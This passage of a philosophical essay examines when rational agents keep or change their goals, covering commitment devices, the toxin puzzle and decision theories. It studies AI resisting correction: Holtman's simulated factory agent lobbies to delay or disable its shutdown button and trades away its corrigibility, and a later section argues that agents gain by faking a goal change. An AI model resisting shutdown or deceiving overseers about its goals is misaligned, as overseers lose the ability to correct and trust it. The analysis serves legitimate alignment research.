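The method has an awkward consequence for an agent that can choose any goal. Suppose a pill would make the woman care only about counting grains of sand, and she would then value her life at 500. Her present self values that life at 0. With equal weights, taking the pill is worth 250, more than either of her other options. If the sand counter's weight, w, were 1, she would choose as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent does. Pettigrew allows the weights to depend on how much the selves have in common. If w were only 0.1, the pill would be worth 50 and she would refuse it. But her present self then decides how much such a different future self should count, which makes the method somewhat closer to the current-goal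 test.

### Learning what the goal was

An agent can seem to change its goals when it has only learned how to achieve them. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish preferences that change because someone has learned something about the world from preferences that change fundamentally. For example, an author who wants to fill a gap in the literature may decide to write on a subject after finding that nobody has written an introduction to it. Someone who simply loses his taste for philosophy has changed more fundamentally.

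Bostrom adds that people often seem happy to let their values drift, and he thinks this may be because they don't know precisely what their values are. They want to be able to revise their beliefs about those values as they learn more.

To tell whether an agent's values changed or it only learned something, we could ask what the earlier agent would have chosen if it had known everything the later one knows. If it would have made the same choices as the later agent, it only lacked information. The man who feared becoming boring could have known exactly how he would live as a father and still have disliked the idea, so his values changed. In Paul's cases this question may have no answer, because the person can get the information only by having the experience that changes them.

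Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that any complex goal leaves an agent a lot to learn about what satisfies it. He asks whether staples, clips too flimsy to use, or clips only 20 nanometres long count as paperclips. Suppose a machine can make 1,000 tiny clips or 500 ordinary ones, and thinks there is a 40% chance that tiny ones count. Making the tiny clips would yield 400 paperclips on average, so it makes the ordinary ones. If it then learns that tiny clips do count, it will switch to making them without changing its goal, which was always to make whatever really counts as a paperclip.

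Petersen sees a dilemma here, which he traces to David Hume. If an agent revises its final goal for a reason, it must be judging that goal by some other standard, and this standard seems to be its real final goal. If it has no reason, the revision is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn what to want. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, we think he has changed his basic values and is better for it. A goal as vague as happiness would hardly have guided him, even if we say he wanted it all along.

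Petersen argues that an agent can judge a goal by whether it fits with the agent's other goals and beliefs. He thinks this standard of coherence has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal in its own right. An agent whose goal both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres has to revise something. It can't use the current-goal test to decide what to revise, because U1 itself is in dispute.

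Coherence may not settle the matter either, since dropping either the requirement or the ban would remove the conflict. Petersen is more hopeful about coherence, arguing that a machine trying to make its goals coherent would consider what its designers meant, then what other people want, and would end up reasoning ethically. He thinks there is about a 30% chance that this is true of superintelligent machines in general, and concedes that the argument would not apply to a machine with a simple, exactly specified goal.

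### Agents built to accept correction

Designers might want to build this exception into a machine so that it lets people change its goals. An agent is corrigible if it doesn't resist when authorised people try to change its goals. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, points out that an agent which learns its goals from human feedback is somewhat corrigible but has an incentive to manipulate people into giving it easier goals. An agent with a fixed utility function has an incentive to stop people from changing that function at all.

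In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for a corrigible agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when people press the button, and it shouldn't prevent them from pressing it or cause them to press it. Any agents it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal. Holtman reports that they proved the designs they considered fail the requirement about building other agents, and that they concluded the problem was wide open.

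#### Why a plain maximizer resists

Holtman's example is an agent that runs a car factory and can make ten cars in each time step. An electric car always earns it 1 point. A petrol car earns it 2 points until people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses it 2 points after that. The agent therefore makes petrol cars before the button is pressed, earning 20 points a step, and electric cars afterwards, earning 10.

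People will press the button at the end of the sixth step unless the agent interferes. It can make nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a delay. If this delays the press by one step, the agent loses 2 points on the missing car but gains 10 by making petrol cars for one step longer. In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbied whenever it had any power to do so. When one round of lobbying could delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, the agent prevented it for all 25 steps of the factory's lifetime.

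This agent's utility function already covers what to do after people press the button, and the agent would obey if they did. It resists the press only because it expects to get less reward afterwards. The designers could raise the reward for electric cars to 2 points after the press, so that the agent would get 20 points either way. But the figure would have to be exactly right, because in the simulations the agent lobbied for a delay when the reward was 1.5 and for an earlier press when it was 2.5. The designers would also have to set the figure before starting the agent, because otherwise it could lobby them about that too.

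#### Holtman's correction

Holtman's solution, which builds on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, has the agent work out the right figure when people press the button. At that moment it receives a one-time credit:

credit = value expected if the button had not been pressed − value expected now

If ten steps remain and we ignore discounting, the agent would have earned 200 points from petrol cars and can now earn 100 from electric ones, so the credit is 100. Its total is 200 whether or not people press the button, so it gains nothing by delaying or hurrying them. Once it has the credit, it can't change the amount, so it makes electric cars to earn the other 100. In Holtman's simulations, the corrected agent made petrol cars for six steps and then electric ones at every level of lobbying power tested.

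The agent accepts correction without giving up its utility function. The function contains the rule that applies before the button is pressed, the rule that applies afterwards, and the credit, and the agent protects all three. Holtman gave it a chance to change the reward that its first rule assigns to electric cars. It was indifferent to values below 2, since it would still have made petrol cars, but it refused values of 2 or more. He also proves that, under certain conditions, it will protect the second rule as long as people might press the button.

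So Holtman's agent isn't an exception to goal preservation, although it might look like one when it switches from petrol to electric cars. Unlike the agent that becomes compassionate, it keeps the same utility function throughout, and the button determines which part of that function applies.

#### What the design costs

Because of the credit, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. In one simulation, it improved its petrol assembly line just before the button press ended petrol production, so it never used the improvement. In another, it wouldn't give up a single car to save equipment it would need to make electric cars. Holtman fixed the second problem by adding a large penalty for letting the agent's prospects after the button press fall too low.

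The credit also doesn't remove other reasons to interfere with the button. If disabling the button raised car production by 1%, the agent would disable it. Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to disable. For instance, people could regularly send the agent coded messages that permit it to continue, and stop sending them when they want to press the button. The agent would have to break the code or steal the key to get around this. He also cites another of his papers, in which an agent that meets all the requirements still does some lobbying for other reasons.

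The agent can even trade away its corrigibility. Holtman imagines a magical cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars for removing the credit from its utility function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies to delay the button press. The trade passes the current-goal test because the agent values six cars more than what it expects to lose.

When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the utility function, the agent turned down 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. But an agent with such a large penalty may devote a lot of resources to guarding its utility function against very unlikely accidents, such as a meteorite strike. It is also easier to extort. If someone threatens to alter its function unless it hands over two petrol cars, together worth 4 points, it should hand them over whenever it thinks the threat has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being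 real.

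## Would something short of a new goal do?

Holtman's agent switches from petrol to electric cars without changing its utility function. Other agents with a reason to act differently may also be able to do so with the goals they already have. So even if an agent would do better by acting differently, it doesn't follow that it should have different goals.

The right-hand side of the current-goal test, E[U1 | keep U1], therefore has to mean the most the agent can expect from any method that leaves U1 in place, after subtracting what the agent gives up to use that method. On day 0, a rewrite was worth up to 2.5 units to the present-biased agent, because it would then wait for 15 units (worth 7.5) instead of taking 10 (worth 5). But if the agent could also make itself wait by signing a contract that requires giving up 0.5, the rewrite has to require giving up less than 0.5.

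The alternatives below start with those that leave the agent's mind alone and end with one that briefly wrecks it.

### Contracts and penalties

On day 0 the agent could sign a contract to pay a friend 3 units if it takes the 10 on day 10. Taking the 10 would then leave it with 7 units, but waiting is worth 7.5 to it, so it waits and never pays the penalty. A contract would also have reassured Alice, who had no reason to believe the agent's promise of a reward. If a court will fine the agent 5 units for breaking its word, the agent will hand over the 4 it promised, and Alice can see this from the contract without knowing the agent's intentions.

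The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who always means to save for retirement but spends the money first. She could join a scheme at work that takes part of her pay, starting next month, and charges her heavily for early withdrawals. The delay should make signing up easier for a present-biased person.

The penalty has to be large enough, and an agent that underestimates its own bias may choose one that isn't. Suppose the agent expects that on day 10 it will value the 15 units at 9, but it will actually value them at 7.5. A penalty of 2 seems large enough. But on day 10 the agent takes the 10, pays the 2 and keeps 8, which is still better than 7.5. Those 8 units are worth 4 from the standpoint of day 0, so the agent is worse off than it would have been without the contract.

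The friend must also refuse to tear up the contract for a small payment, which was the weak point of Schelling's bet over the house. Contracts fail altogether if nobody can check what the agent did or if the agent is too powerful to punish.

### Removing the option

Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would lure him into danger. He told his companions to tie him to the mast and to resist his attempts to get free. This made the wrong choice impossible, so he didn't need to guess how strong the temptation would be, as he would have if he were setting a penalty in a contract.

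But a lock also prevents choices the agent would have been right to make. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an emergency in which the day-10 reward would be worth 30 units instead of 10. The table gives the value of each precaution on day 0, before subtracting its cost.

| Precaution | No emergency | Emergency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| Lock away the day-10 reward | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
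| Contract with a 3-unit penalty | 7.5 | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| Rewrite that removes the bias | 7.5 | 15 | 8.25 |

The lock is better than doing nothing as long as the chance of an emergency is below 25%. The rewrite is best because the patient agent waits on an ordinary day and still takes the 30 units in an emergency. But it is only 0.15 units better than the contract, so the contract would be better if the rewrite used up more than 0.15 extra units.

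The agent could also keep its own goals and build a helper with different ones to choose for it, provided the agent couldn't overrule the helper when the choice came up.

### Do people want to bind themselves?

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines. They designed an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the client had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, despite the restriction. The researchers randomly assigned half of the clients in their sample to be offered the account, a quarter to be visited and encouraged to save in the usual way, and a quarter to receive neither the offer nor the visit.

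Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28.4%) opened an account. Before the offer, surveyors had asked clients to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum in a month, and then between a smaller sum in six months and a larger sum in seven. Women who were impatient only in the first choice were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. The difference for men was small and could easily have been due to chance.

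After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group offered the account than in the group that heard nothing. That is roughly 80% of what clients had at the start, but the difference meets only the loosest conventional standard for statistical significance. The average gain over clients who only got a visit could have been due to chance, but clients offered the account were 6.4 percentage points more likely than those clients to increase their savings by over a fifth.

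About half of the accounts never received another deposit after the first. But of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year, the owners of 109 left the money in. Ashraf and colleagues call the effect on clients' welfare ambiguous, since people may need the money they can't withdraw.

Later trials had similar results. J-PAL's *Commitments to Save* (2021) reviews twelve randomized trials of 21 savings products in Africa and Asia. More than 20% of people took up each product, but many hardly used it. When a second Philippine bank offered a similar account, 42% of clients opened one, and only 21% of those deposited any money. Some people preferred weaker restrictions. In Kenya, 74% of those offered a metal savings box used it when they kept the key themselves, compared with 65% when a charity worker kept it. *When Commitment Fails* describes a Philippine account with regular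 instalments, for which clients set their own penalty for default. The account greatly increased average savings, but the study also examines whether people are good at choosing the right contract, which the agent with the 2-unit penalty failed to do.

These results show that a substantial minority of people will restrict their own future choices for no reward, but not that those people want different preferences. The bank had no way to make its clients more patient. A client who wished she were more patient and one who only wanted her roof money to be safe would both have opened the account.

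Some clients may have wanted protection from other people rather than from themselves. IPA's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on things like sewing machines and kitchen appliances when offered the account, which suggests that it kept money away from their husbands. The limited use of strict accounts also doesn't show that people are content with their preferences. A person might refuse a locked account because she fears an emergency, but gladly accept a change to her preferences that still let her respond to one.

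### Sticking to the plan

Contracts and locks usually require someone else's help, which an agent wouldn't need if it could simply carry out its plans. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can be resolute, meaning it carries out a plan it did well to adopt, even when another action would suit its preferences better at the time. On his view, being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves the agent's concerns, and an agent that reconsiders everything at every moment often does badly by its own standards.

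The present-biased agent has some reason to listen. Suppose that on day 10 it knows it will face the same choice twice more, and believes that whatever it does now, it will do every time. Waiting all three times is worth 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 22.5, while giving in all three times is worth 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. But giving in today and waiting the other two times would be worth 25, so the agent will be tempted to treat today as an exception. Its resolve will last only if it believes that today's choice settles the others. If the choice comes only once, giving in is worth 2.5 more to the agent than waiting.

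Michael Bratman, another philosopher who thinks plans have this kind of authority, adds that a planner should consider how the choice will look once the plan is over, since someone who spends her retirement savings will regret it. In later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that when rationality requires sticking to a plan, there may be rational pressure to change the preferences that conflict with it. If that is right, resolve is more a way of getting new preferences than an alternative to them.

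David Gauthier's constrained maximization applies a similar idea to promises. An agent with this disposition cooperates with like-minded people. Its goals stay the same, but it doesn't take every chance to advance them. Gauthier judges the disposition by whether having it makes the agent's life go better, and he counts an act as rational if it comes from a disposition that does. The disposition benefits the agent only if other people can detect it. Gauthier thought they often could, because we are "translucent" and can't reliably hide our intentions.

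The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) attacked the last step of this argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. He imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The victim sensibly turns himself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent has reason to believe that acquiring it has made its life go better. Parfit replied that the disposition could pass this test because it had saved the victim's life years ago, even though it is about to kill him. He concluded that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it.

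Parfit seems right about the coconut, but an agent choosing how to protect itself needs to know whether the disposition will hold when the time comes, not what to call the act. A disposition is less likely to hold than a new goal, because an agent that has come to dislike breaking promises will want to stay that way, while one that still wants only its 10 units but is disposed to keep its word would be glad to lose the disposition as soon as Alice has played Nice.

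### Intending to drink the toxin

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) suggests that an agent might be unable to adopt such a plan. In this thought experiment, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

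Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. You can see now that you will then have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Planning to change your mind after midnight doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

Your son suggests signing away your fortune to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink. That would work, but the billionaire's contract forbids it, along with hypnosis and similar tricks. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

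Gauthier and McClennen disagree. They hold that if you did well to adopt the plan, drinking the toxin is rational, so a rational person can form the intention and collect the money. Many philosophers who approve of using resolve against temptation cannot believe this. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) builds a model that identifies the best course of action, but concludes that recommending it is useless to a rational player because the action is itself irrational.

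Kavka's argument also applies to temptation. On day 10 the present-biased agent does have a reason to wait, since it will get 15 units the next day. But if it knows on day 0 that it will have a stronger reason to take the 10, it can't intend to wait, any more than you can intend to drink the toxin. It needs to expect that its resolve will hold, and it can't make itself expect that just because doing so would be useful.

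Kavka allows one exception. People who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves could promise to drink, and would then really intend to. These people differ from others in what they want. If the illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000, and breaking such a promise would feel worse, you will drink and end up $990,000 ahead. Acquiring this pride during the evening would therefore pass the current-goal test, although the billionaire would probably count it as one of the forbidden tricks.

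### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Some decision theorists think the agent can escape the difficulty by changing how it chooses, without changing what it wants. Their standard test case also comes from Parfit (1984), who imagines in *Reasons and Persons* that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He promises a passing stranger a large reward for driving him home. In the story, Parfit can't lie convincingly and never does what he believes will be worse for him. Both of them therefore know that he won't pay once he is home, so the stranger leaves him there.

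*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives figures for a version in which the agent could die in the desert. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. If the driver is equally good at recognising honest and dishonest promises, the two policies compare as follows.

- An agent that will pay gets a lift 99% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990.
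- An agent that won't pay gets a lift only when the driver misses the lie. Its expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000.

Paying would be the better policy even if the driver were right only 51% of the time. But an agent that follows causal decision theory won't pay, because it is already safe in the city and paying would cause nothing good. An evidential agent won't pay either. It already knows that it is safe, so paying would only be evidence that it had lost $1,000.

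A functional agent pays because the driver has, in effect, already worked out the output of its decision rule in her head. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators doing the same sum in different places. If one gave a different answer, so would the other. The agent therefore doesn't consider a case in which it refuses to pay but an accurate driver rescued it anyway. Updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, reaches the same result. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy, such as "pay if I get to the city", by how well it does on average, judged from the outset, and doesn't choose again after learning that it is safe.

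Either kind of agent keeps its promise without changing its goals. If Alice could predict such an agent well, it would pay her and get 6 units with no new term in its utility function. It could also deter an attack without valuing revenge, because it would retaliate whenever a policy of retaliating was worthwhile overall.

Defenders of causal decision theory answer that some situations reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the driver doesn't care how anyone reasons, only whether they will pay. They also point out that a causal agent would gladly bind itself to pay if it could do so beforehand, and they ask why it should need the binding. Whoever is right, a causal agent that expects to meet such drivers has reason to change something about itself. It could replace its decision rule and leave its goals alone, and that one change would cover every promise it later makes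 to someone who can predict it.

But such a rule has limits. The agent has to work out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, though they think people manage it well enough in practice. Other agents also have to predict the decision. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens this to judging someone by reputation. A stranger with no reputation and an unreadable mind gains nothing from being the kind of agent that pays. The rule doesn't remove a present bias either. In a one-off choice on day 10, taking the 10 units is still the agent's best policy by its ranking that day.

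#### Acting as if it had the goal

Bostrom notes that his evidential agent, which treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do, could act as if it had an altruistic goal without adopting one. Suppose it can give up 1 unit to help such an agent, and would gain 3 if that agent helped it. If it helps, it thinks the other agent is 80% likely to help too; if it doesn't, 20%. Helping is then worth 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 units, and not helping is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. So it helps without caring about the other agent, and by its own standard, adopting an altruistic goal would gain it nothing more.

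The hitchhiker case shows when it isn't enough for an agent to act as if it had a new goal. An evidential agent will want to do this only while its choice is evidence about something it doesn't know. If it learns that the other agent has already helped, giving up its own unit becomes a pure loss, so it stops. An agent that had really become altruistic would still give it up. So if others will judge the evidential agent by what it would do after learning the result, it may have reason to adopt the goal after all, or to start choosing policies rather than individual actions.

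### Making oneself irrational

In Parfit's most extreme case, an agent gives up rational choice altogether for a while. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to start shooting the man's children unless he opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. The man realises that the robber may well kill him and his children even if he opens the safe, because they could describe the robber's car.

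The man, who has read Schelling, drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats and torture no longer affect what he does, and he is unlikely to write down the robber's number plate, so the robber may as well leave. Suppose that without the drug, there is a 50% chance that someone in the family will die, and that with it, there is a 10% chance that the robber kills someone and a further 5% chance that the man does. Taking the drug is then clearly the better choice.

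Parfit calls this rational irrationality. It was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence isn't. Gauthier objected that the crazy behaviour is rational, since it convinces the robber. In his 2001 paper, Parfit changes the story so that the robber sees the man drink the drug and knows what it does. When the man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, he convinces nobody of anything. This seems to show that a theory of rationality can recommend becoming irrational without approving of everything the person then does.

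The drug doesn't give the man a new goal. He still loves his children, but his love no longer guides what he does, so threatening them is pointless. Like a taste for revenge, the drug works only if the other side knows about it, but it has the advantage of wearing off. The drug wouldn't help with promises, because an agent that acts at random can't assure Alice that it will pay her.

### When only a new goal will do

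All these alternatives change what the agent does or can do, so they don't help if the goal itself is what matters. An agent that wants to be compassionate can't satisfy that wish by signing a contract to be kind. A contract also won't satisfy a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot unless he sees the agent's utility function change. Resolve doesn't free any of the memory the goal takes up, though compressing or archiving part of the goal might.

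With promises, threats and present bias, what matters is behaviour, so a new goal has to compete with the alternatives. It is the only thing that will serve if all of these conditions hold:

1. Nobody can enforce a contract with the agent, because they can't check what it does, can't punish it, or would let it buy its way out.
2. The agent can't remove the tempting option, or would lose more by removing it than it would gain.
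3. It can't count on its own resolve or decision rule to carry out the plan when the time comes, and can't change the rule so that it would.
4. If the plan depends on other people's trust or fear, they can read the agent's goals but can't otherwise predict what it will do.

Even then, the benefits of changing the goal have to outweigh the drawbacks. The present-biased agent could meet the first three conditions just by living alone. It would have no one to hold it to a contract or tie it up, and it could open any lock it had made for itself.

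## What the exceptions do to the instrumental convergence argument

A present-biased agent living alone, or one facing a villain with a brain scanner, may have no substitute for adopting a new goal. Whether such cases weaken the argument that AI systems will protect their goals depends on what the argument is supposed to show.

### Usefulness, rational choice and resistance

People use the argument to support three claims of increasing strength:

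1. Keeping its final goals usually helps an agent achieve them.
2. Rational agents will usually keep their final goals.
3. Advanced AI systems will resist people who try to change their final goals.

Bostrom's statement of the convergence thesis goes from what is useful to agents to how they will behave in one sentence. Thorstad says in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that we may have reason to treat the two separately. Gallow explains why it is unsafe to infer behaviour from usefulness. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway.

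An agent can likewise benefit from keeping its goal without benefiting from a particular way of protecting it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault will erase the chess robot's goal and lose it 60 wins. The expected loss is 0.6 wins. If making a backup takes as long as playing two games, the robot gives up 1.2 expected wins to make one, so it shouldn't.

The claim about AI systems also requires that the system has final goals, foresees the change and can do something about it, and that resisting is better than its other options. Suppose the robot's engineers want it to spend half its time on checkers, which would leave it with 30 chess wins instead of 60. If it resists, it keeps its goal with probability q, and otherwise the engineers scrap the robot. Resisting gives it 60q expected wins, compared with 30 if it accepts the change, so it should resist only if q is more than a half. A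 robot with a lower chance of success would let the engineers change its goal, even though it would win more chess games by keeping it.

The exceptions bear on the three claims as follows.

| Exception | Does keeping the goal help? | What does a rational agent do? | How does an AI respond to people who want to change its goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | No, if "the goal" means the formula that will reverse its ranking | Rewrites the formula, if it foresees the reversal | Welcomes the removal of tomorrow's bias but not of today's |
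| Others can read its goals | No, if they would treat it enough better with different ones | Changes, if nothing less drastic would do | Accepts if they offer or threaten enough |
| Storage | No, for a part that takes more room than it is worth | Archives, compresses or deletes that part | Resists changes to the parts it still needs |
| Preferences about preferences | No, if the goal itself calls for a different one | Makes the change it wants | Helps with that change and resists others |

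Each exception is a case where keeping the goal doesn't help, so it limits the claim that keeping goals is useful and the claim about rational agents that depends on it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues instead that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep a goal, even if keeping it is useful.

Two of the exceptions hardly affect the claim about AI systems, because people who correct an AI usually want to change what it tries to bring about in the world. They are unlikely to care only about its impatience or about a clause it was going to delete anyway. The exceptions that matter for correction involve readable goals and preferences about preferences.

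### Why the prediction depends on the agent's neighbours

The balance of power provides the best case that the exceptions weaken the convergence argument. Miller and colleagues expect an AI without rivals to keep its goals and one with a few powerful rivals to change them somewhat. They think an AI among many near-equals may give up almost all its original goals. An earlier draft, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, predicted without qualification that it would, but the published paper says this will happen "under certain plausible conditions".

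If these exceptions hold, knowing that an agent is rational isn't enough to predict whether it will keep its goals. We also need to know what other agents are around, what they can find out about it and what they can do to it. Bostrom allowed for this by claiming only that the instrumental convergence thesis holds in a wide range of situations. But the thesis was attractive because it seemed to let us predict an AI's behaviour while knowing very little about the AI or its circumstances.

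A single agent can pass through different environments. In Miller and colleagues' story, an AI changes its goals to reassure its programmers, but eventually becomes too strong for anyone on Earth to challenge and has no further reason to change them. Much later it meets its equals in space, and its goals start to shift again. Between these two periods of change, it most consistently protects its goals, which are the ones it adopted while it was weak.

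Other commonly listed convergent aims have the same kinds of exception. Miller and colleagues observe that almost any agent would do better by becoming more rational, except when others would treat a rational agent worse or when the agent's final goal includes being irrational. Parfit's father, who drank the drug to protect his children, is an example of the first exception. Gallow adds that having more options than other people can cause resentment and competition, so even extra options can make an agent worse off. Goal preservation therefore isn't unusually fragile, since any aim can lose its value if other agents can see someone pursuing it and respond.

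### Strong and weak orthogonality

Miller and colleagues could have presented their cases as exceptions to goal-content integrity. They chose to present them as counterexamples to a version of the orthogonality thesis, which they divide into two:

- The strong thesis says that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.
- The weak thesis says that for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible.

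They count their cases against the strong thesis because an AI's decision to change its goals usually depends on how intelligent it is. The AI in their story changes its goals only after it reaches roughly human intelligence, which alarms its programmers and lets it see that an empty promise won't reassure them. In that environment, its intelligence and final goal don't vary independently. The story doesn't refute the weak thesis, because the same AI could have become just as intelligent and kept its original goal if it had been alone.

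One of Bostrom's examples shows what would threaten the weak thesis. A superintelligent AI whose final goal was to be stupid would set about making itself stupid in any environment, so the combination of superintelligence and that goal would not last long anywhere.

How much these cases weaken the claim that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal depends on what "compatible" means. Someone could build a superintelligent paperclip maximizer and put it among powerful rivals, though the combination of intelligence and goal might not last. It might even last if nobody could read the AI's goals. Bostrom writes that intelligence "could in principle be combined" with almost any goal, and a combination that later breaks down still satisfies that. The cases are therefore better described as limits on goal-content integrity, which is a claim about whether goals last.

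Their description does show, as this alternative would not, that a system's intelligence is evidence about what it wants when agents can read each other's goals. A highly intelligent agent in that situation has probably noticed the benefits of being trusted, so we should think it more likely that it really dislikes breaking promises than we would if it lived alone.

### A narrower claim that survives

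The exceptions arguably sharpen the convergence argument because they all pass the current-goal test. The present-biased agent and the agent that adopts a taste for revenge both judge the change by the goals they already have. So the exceptions are evidence for the reasoning behind goal preservation, even though they conflict with the prediction that goals will stay the same. On this view, the claim to defend is that an agent which judges changes by its present goals will resist any change those goals don't favour.

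This claim may look too safe to be interesting, because if an agent seems to change its goals for no reason, a defender could always say that we had misdescribed them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* records such an exchange. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a brilliant paperclip maximizer couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Olle Häggström, one of Miller's co-authors, replied that if it did, its goal must have been to maximize paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to maximize them.

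That reply is reasonable in a thought experiment, where the author decides the goal. It is less helpful for a real system, because it could explain away any behaviour. To test the narrower claim, we have to identify the agent's goals beforehand, for example from the trade-offs it makes when nobody is offering to change its goals.

Once we have done that, we can use the claim to make definite predictions. A person who changes an agent's goals for their own purposes has no particular reason to choose a change that serves the agent's, so the agent will usually refuse. But we can work out what would persuade it. The chess robot will agree to spend half its time on checkers if the offer includes a computer fast enough for more than 200 games, because half of those games would be chess and would bring it more than 60 wins. We couldn't work out that threshold from the simpler claim that agents protect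 their goals.

#### New convergent aims

The exceptions also suggest additions to Bostrom's list, such as proving that a change of goals is genuine and guarding against reversion. These would be convergent instrumental goals in his sense, but they apply in fewer situations than survival or resources, because an agent needs proof only when others are observing it and can revert only after its goals have changed.

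Successfully faking a change of goals would serve an agent's original goals even better than a real change, so these agents all want others to believe them. They will be honest only if deception is too likely to fail.

A larger AI may find it harder to deceive others. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI spread across light years would have to store its code in many places and would struggle to coordinate its actions well enough to hide its goals. As an AI expands, it may therefore need other agents' goodwill less but reveal more of its goals to them.

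### How large is the bias towards keeping goals?

Nobody can say what proportion of decisions favour goal preservation, because nobody knows how to list all the decisions that agents might face. Gallow instead takes a simple decision and asks what an agent would do if we drew its desires at random. His agent, Sia, can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or she can change them, in which case she will certainly choose a. The three possible outcomes are therefore a with her old desires, b with her old desires, and a with new desires.

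He makes three main assumptions about the random draw:

- We expect each outcome to satisfy Sia's desires equally well on average.
- Each outcome is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Learning how much she values one outcome tells us nothing about how much she values the others.

If Sia keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two outcomes she prefers. If she changes them, she gets a third outcome. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them, but gives no exact figure. If we also assume that the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so she keeps her desires with a probability of two thirds. If some values vary more widely than others, his assumptions allow any probability from just over a half to three quarters.

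This is a modest bias, but it depends heavily on how the draw treats Sia's attitude to her own desires. Suppose she cared only about whether she got a or b. She would keep her desires if she preferred b, and be indifferent if she preferred a, since she would get a either way. She would never want to change. So in Gallow's full version, every Sia who wants new desires wants them because she places some value on having changed.

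Sia therefore has a second-order preference, and the draw makes such preferences as strong as any others. Omohundro argued that designers would have little use for goals about a system's own goals. If he is right, the draw includes far too many agents that want their desires to change. If Sia cared only slightly about whether her desires changed, even a small drawback to changing them would lead her to keep them every time.

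The number of options matters as much, because Sia is more likely to choose whichever course offers her more outcomes. If keeping her desires gave her ten outcomes to choose from and changing them gave her one, and all the values came from the same distribution, she would keep them with a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. But suppose others can read her desires and would respond to each of eight possible new sets with a different outcome that she couldn't get otherwise. If keeping her desires offers only two outcomes, she changes them with a probability of 80%.

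Gallow also describes an agent who has to let her goal change to achieve it. The agent's only goal is to press the left button as often as possible, but pressing it makes pressing the right button her only goal, and pressing the right button restores her original goal. Over 100 turns, she can press the left button 50 times by letting her goal switch back and forth. If she refuses to let it change, she can never press the left button. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom lists a case like this, in which the goal change is an unavoidable side effect of the action that achieves the goal. Everitt and colleagues' model also excludes such cases, because its agents choose their next goal separately from their action in the world.

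#### Objections and replies

Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though he judges the instrumental convergence thesis as a whole mostly false. He says that preserving desires is more likely than changing them in a great many decisions, but that he can't claim anything stronger without assigning probabilities to the decisions.

In one of his more sceptical results, Gallow proves that if Sia can commit herself to a whole plan, then for any two plans she is equally likely to prefer either one. A reader of his online draft objected that almost all the best plans might still begin with the same step, such as improving technology. Gallow answered that plans which open up more choices are more numerous but also less predictable, which counts against them, and that he didn't know which effect would be stronger. His result about keeping desires doesn't have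 this weakness, because it compares the best outcome available after each first step.

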